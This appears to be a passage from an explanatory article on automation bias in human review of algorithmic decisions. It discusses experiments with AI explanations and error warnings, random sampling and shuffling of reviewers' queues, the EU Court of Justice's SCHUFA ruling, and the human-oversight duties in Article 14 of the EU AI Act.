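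Lu gives no figures for these effects, so we can't tell from the interview whether the gain justifies the time evaluators spend reading reasons. In the study, Wang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but that this difference didn't improve the joint decisions. An office that simply told its staff to be sceptical might get more of this unhelpful disagreement.

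A machine's explanations seem to be most useful to someone who can check them against other facts. In an experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they collected and used "soft" information, usually impressions and local knowledge that don't fit on a form, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms.

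Explanations don't reliably help in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-workers in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

### Warning people that the machine makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute tested a simpler remedy in three experiments with students and online participants. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided whether each patient had a disease by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other 10, which all had the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

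The table shows how often they misclassified samples with the mix that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and message | AI on | AI off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no message about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
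| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment, but the same warning made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. The researchers conclude that people should hear how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right, but chance could easily explain the difference between those two messages in the first experiment.

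In the third experiment, participants without AI made errors on about 3% of the 60 samples, compared with about 6% for those with AI, whether or not they had read the warning. The task was so easy that an AI with an error rate of 17% had little to offer, so this result doesn't mean that AI generally makes people worse at their work. But on the samples the AI got wrong, the warned group still made eight times as many errors as the unaided group, so a warning may leave most of the harm from wrong advice in place.

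The warning may have helped more with later decisions, made after the AI was turned off. In those decisions, people who had used the AI without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it. People who had read the warning made fewer errors than the first group and more than the second, but neither difference was significant, so the evidence that the warning protected them is only suggestive.

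Ignorance of the AI's faults can't explain these errors. In the third experiment, more than four-fifths of the people in both AI groups said they had noticed mistakes, and their average estimates of its error rate were close to 20%. In the first experiment, the group that read nothing about accuracy estimated the error rate most accurately but made the most errors. A reviewer who knows one recommendation in six is wrong still has to work out which one, and these participants could have done so by looking carefully at the cells.

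A warning doesn't reduce the number of reviews other cases get, but it can make people distrust good advice. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias.

### Adding random cases to the queue

Hiding the score doesn't help much if a reviewer takes the claim from a pile marked "high", because she knows the category before she opens the file. The agency in the thousand-claim example could mix claims from the low category into her queue without telling her which ones they are. It would also learn something about low-category claims, which its reviewers otherwise never read.

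Suppose the agency sets aside 10% of its 200 reviews for this, and takes them from the medium category.

| Claims read | Without a random sample | With a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 100 | 80 |
| Low | 0 | 20 |
| True cases reached, on average | 36 | 35 |

The 20 medium claims would have included 1.2 true cases on average, and the 20 low claims include 0.2. With the sample, the agency therefore finds about one fewer true case for every 200 reviews. A sample this small will usually contain no true cases, so the agency has to combine several samples.

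If the agency receives a similar batch every week, after a year it will have read 1,040 low claims and found about 12 true cases among them, if its reviewers recognise them all. It could then estimate the prevalence in the low category at roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. If the algorithm had deteriorated and the true figure were 3%, the sample would contain about 31 true cases, which would be hard to mistake for chance. Reading these low claims would mean missing about 50 true cases that the agency would otherwise have reached, out of nearly 1,900.

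A sample this small would hardly affect how reviewers judge the other claims, because true cases would make up 17.5% of the queue instead of 18%. The sample is mainly useful for checking the algorithm, and for that the agency should hide the category from reviewers. A reviewer who knows that a claim is low-risk will demand stronger evidence. If she misses a third of the true cases for that reason, the agency will think the low category is safer than it is.

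Random selection can also show what human review adds. The online lender LendingClub chooses some borrowers at random for verification by a person. *Second Opinions* uses this to compare borrowers with identical credit profiles, with and without human review. Reviewers' decisions led to higher interest rates, and their adjustments helped predict who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted. If the lender had sent only its riskiest borrowers to a reviewer, nobody could have separated the effect of review from the effect of risk.

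### Shuffling the order

To keep expectations about a whole pile from affecting a reviewer, the agency would have to mix the categories thoroughly and hide all the labels. But the labels contain information. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who reads all 1,000 claims and uses the categories perfectly would miss 2 more true cases and raise 47 more false alarms without the labels. Hiding them might still be worthwhile if she would otherwise count the same evidence twice.

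Mixing should work because people in laboratory searches change their standard for reporting a target when targets become rarer. In the most similar remedy from those experiments, Wolfe gave searchers short bursts of common targets with feedback. An agency could do the same with old claims whose outcomes it knows, though this would probably also increase false alarms. Ten such claims in a queue of 200 would take up 5% of the reviews, and the reviewer would learn about her misses, which she seldom does in ordinary work.

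Shuffling claims only within each category misses fewer true cases than shuffling them all together. It still separates the strongest claims, which reviewers might judge less well if they read them one after another. Shuffling the high category loses no true cases, because the agency reads all 100 claims. Shuffling the medium category can lose some, because the agency reads only half of it. If the higher-scoring half contained 8 of the 12 true cases, the agency would reach 8 by reading in order of score but only about 6 by reading a random half.

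Shuffling the claims keeps the algorithm's ranking from determining who is hurt by position bias, but it doesn't remove the bias. A tired reviewer will still be harsher on the last claims she reads. If two people review the same claims, the agency can give each a different order, so that claims one reviewer reads late are likely to come earlier for the other. Fogliato and colleagues took a similar precaution, reshuffling the X-rays for every radiologist so that the order wouldn't distort their results.

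A maximum waiting time guarantees that someone will eventually read a low-scoring case, which neither kind of shuffling does. The limit had little downside in the simulated X-ray department, but the agency in the example can't guarantee that every claim will be read, because it has time for only 200 of its 1,000.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data-protection law restricts decisions that seriously affect people and are based solely on automated processing. It allows them only on limited grounds, such as the person's explicit consent, and requires safeguards. An organisation can avoid these rules by having a member of staff make the final decision, but Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2018 that many of the risks of discrimination are similar either way, because people may approve a computer's output without the time, context or skills to judge it.

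On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice limited this way around the rules. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

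The Court was concerned that applicants would otherwise lose their protection because the work was split between two companies. The lender usually can't explain how the score was produced, and the company that can explain it would not be required to do so.

The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and agreement between the lender's decisions and the score can't settle the question, since an officer who never looked at the score might refuse most of the same people. Officers' first verdicts, made before they see the scores, would be better evidence. If officers had already decided to refuse 90 of 100 low-scoring applicants, the scores would have changed at most 10 refusals. If they had decided to refuse only 30, the lender would find it hard to argue that its staff made the decisions.

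### Whether awareness is enough

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. It doesn't require reviewers to judge a case before seeing the system's output, or to review a random sample of cases. Its closest equivalent is a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. In most uses, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

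These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Awareness alone is a weak safeguard if reviewers behave like the people in these experiments. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed 65% of its wrong instructions. In the third Deusto experiment, people who had noticed the AI's errors kept following them. But the warning Vicente and Matute tested was about the machine's errors, while Article 14 refers to the reviewer's own tendency to rely on the machine. A reviewer may accept that software makes mistakes and still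 believe that she would notice them.

There is still a good case for the duty. A warning takes almost no effort, and it reduced errors considerably in two of the three experiments. The Act also covers very different kinds of work, so requiring one procedure for everybody would sometimes make decisions worse. Making reviewers give their own verdict first might protect a benefits officer working with a poor algorithm, but the veterinary radiologists used their AI less after doing this, although it was more accurate than they were.

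Besides a warning, Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to reverse an output they suspect is wrong. This matters because reviewers can lack that power, as immigration officers did when they needed a supervisor's agreement to release someone. The article allows a provider to use a first verdict or clearer reasons to meet the duty. Although Article 14 doesn't require it, a provider could test which design works by giving reviewers some cases with known wrong outputs and counting how many they catch under each design.
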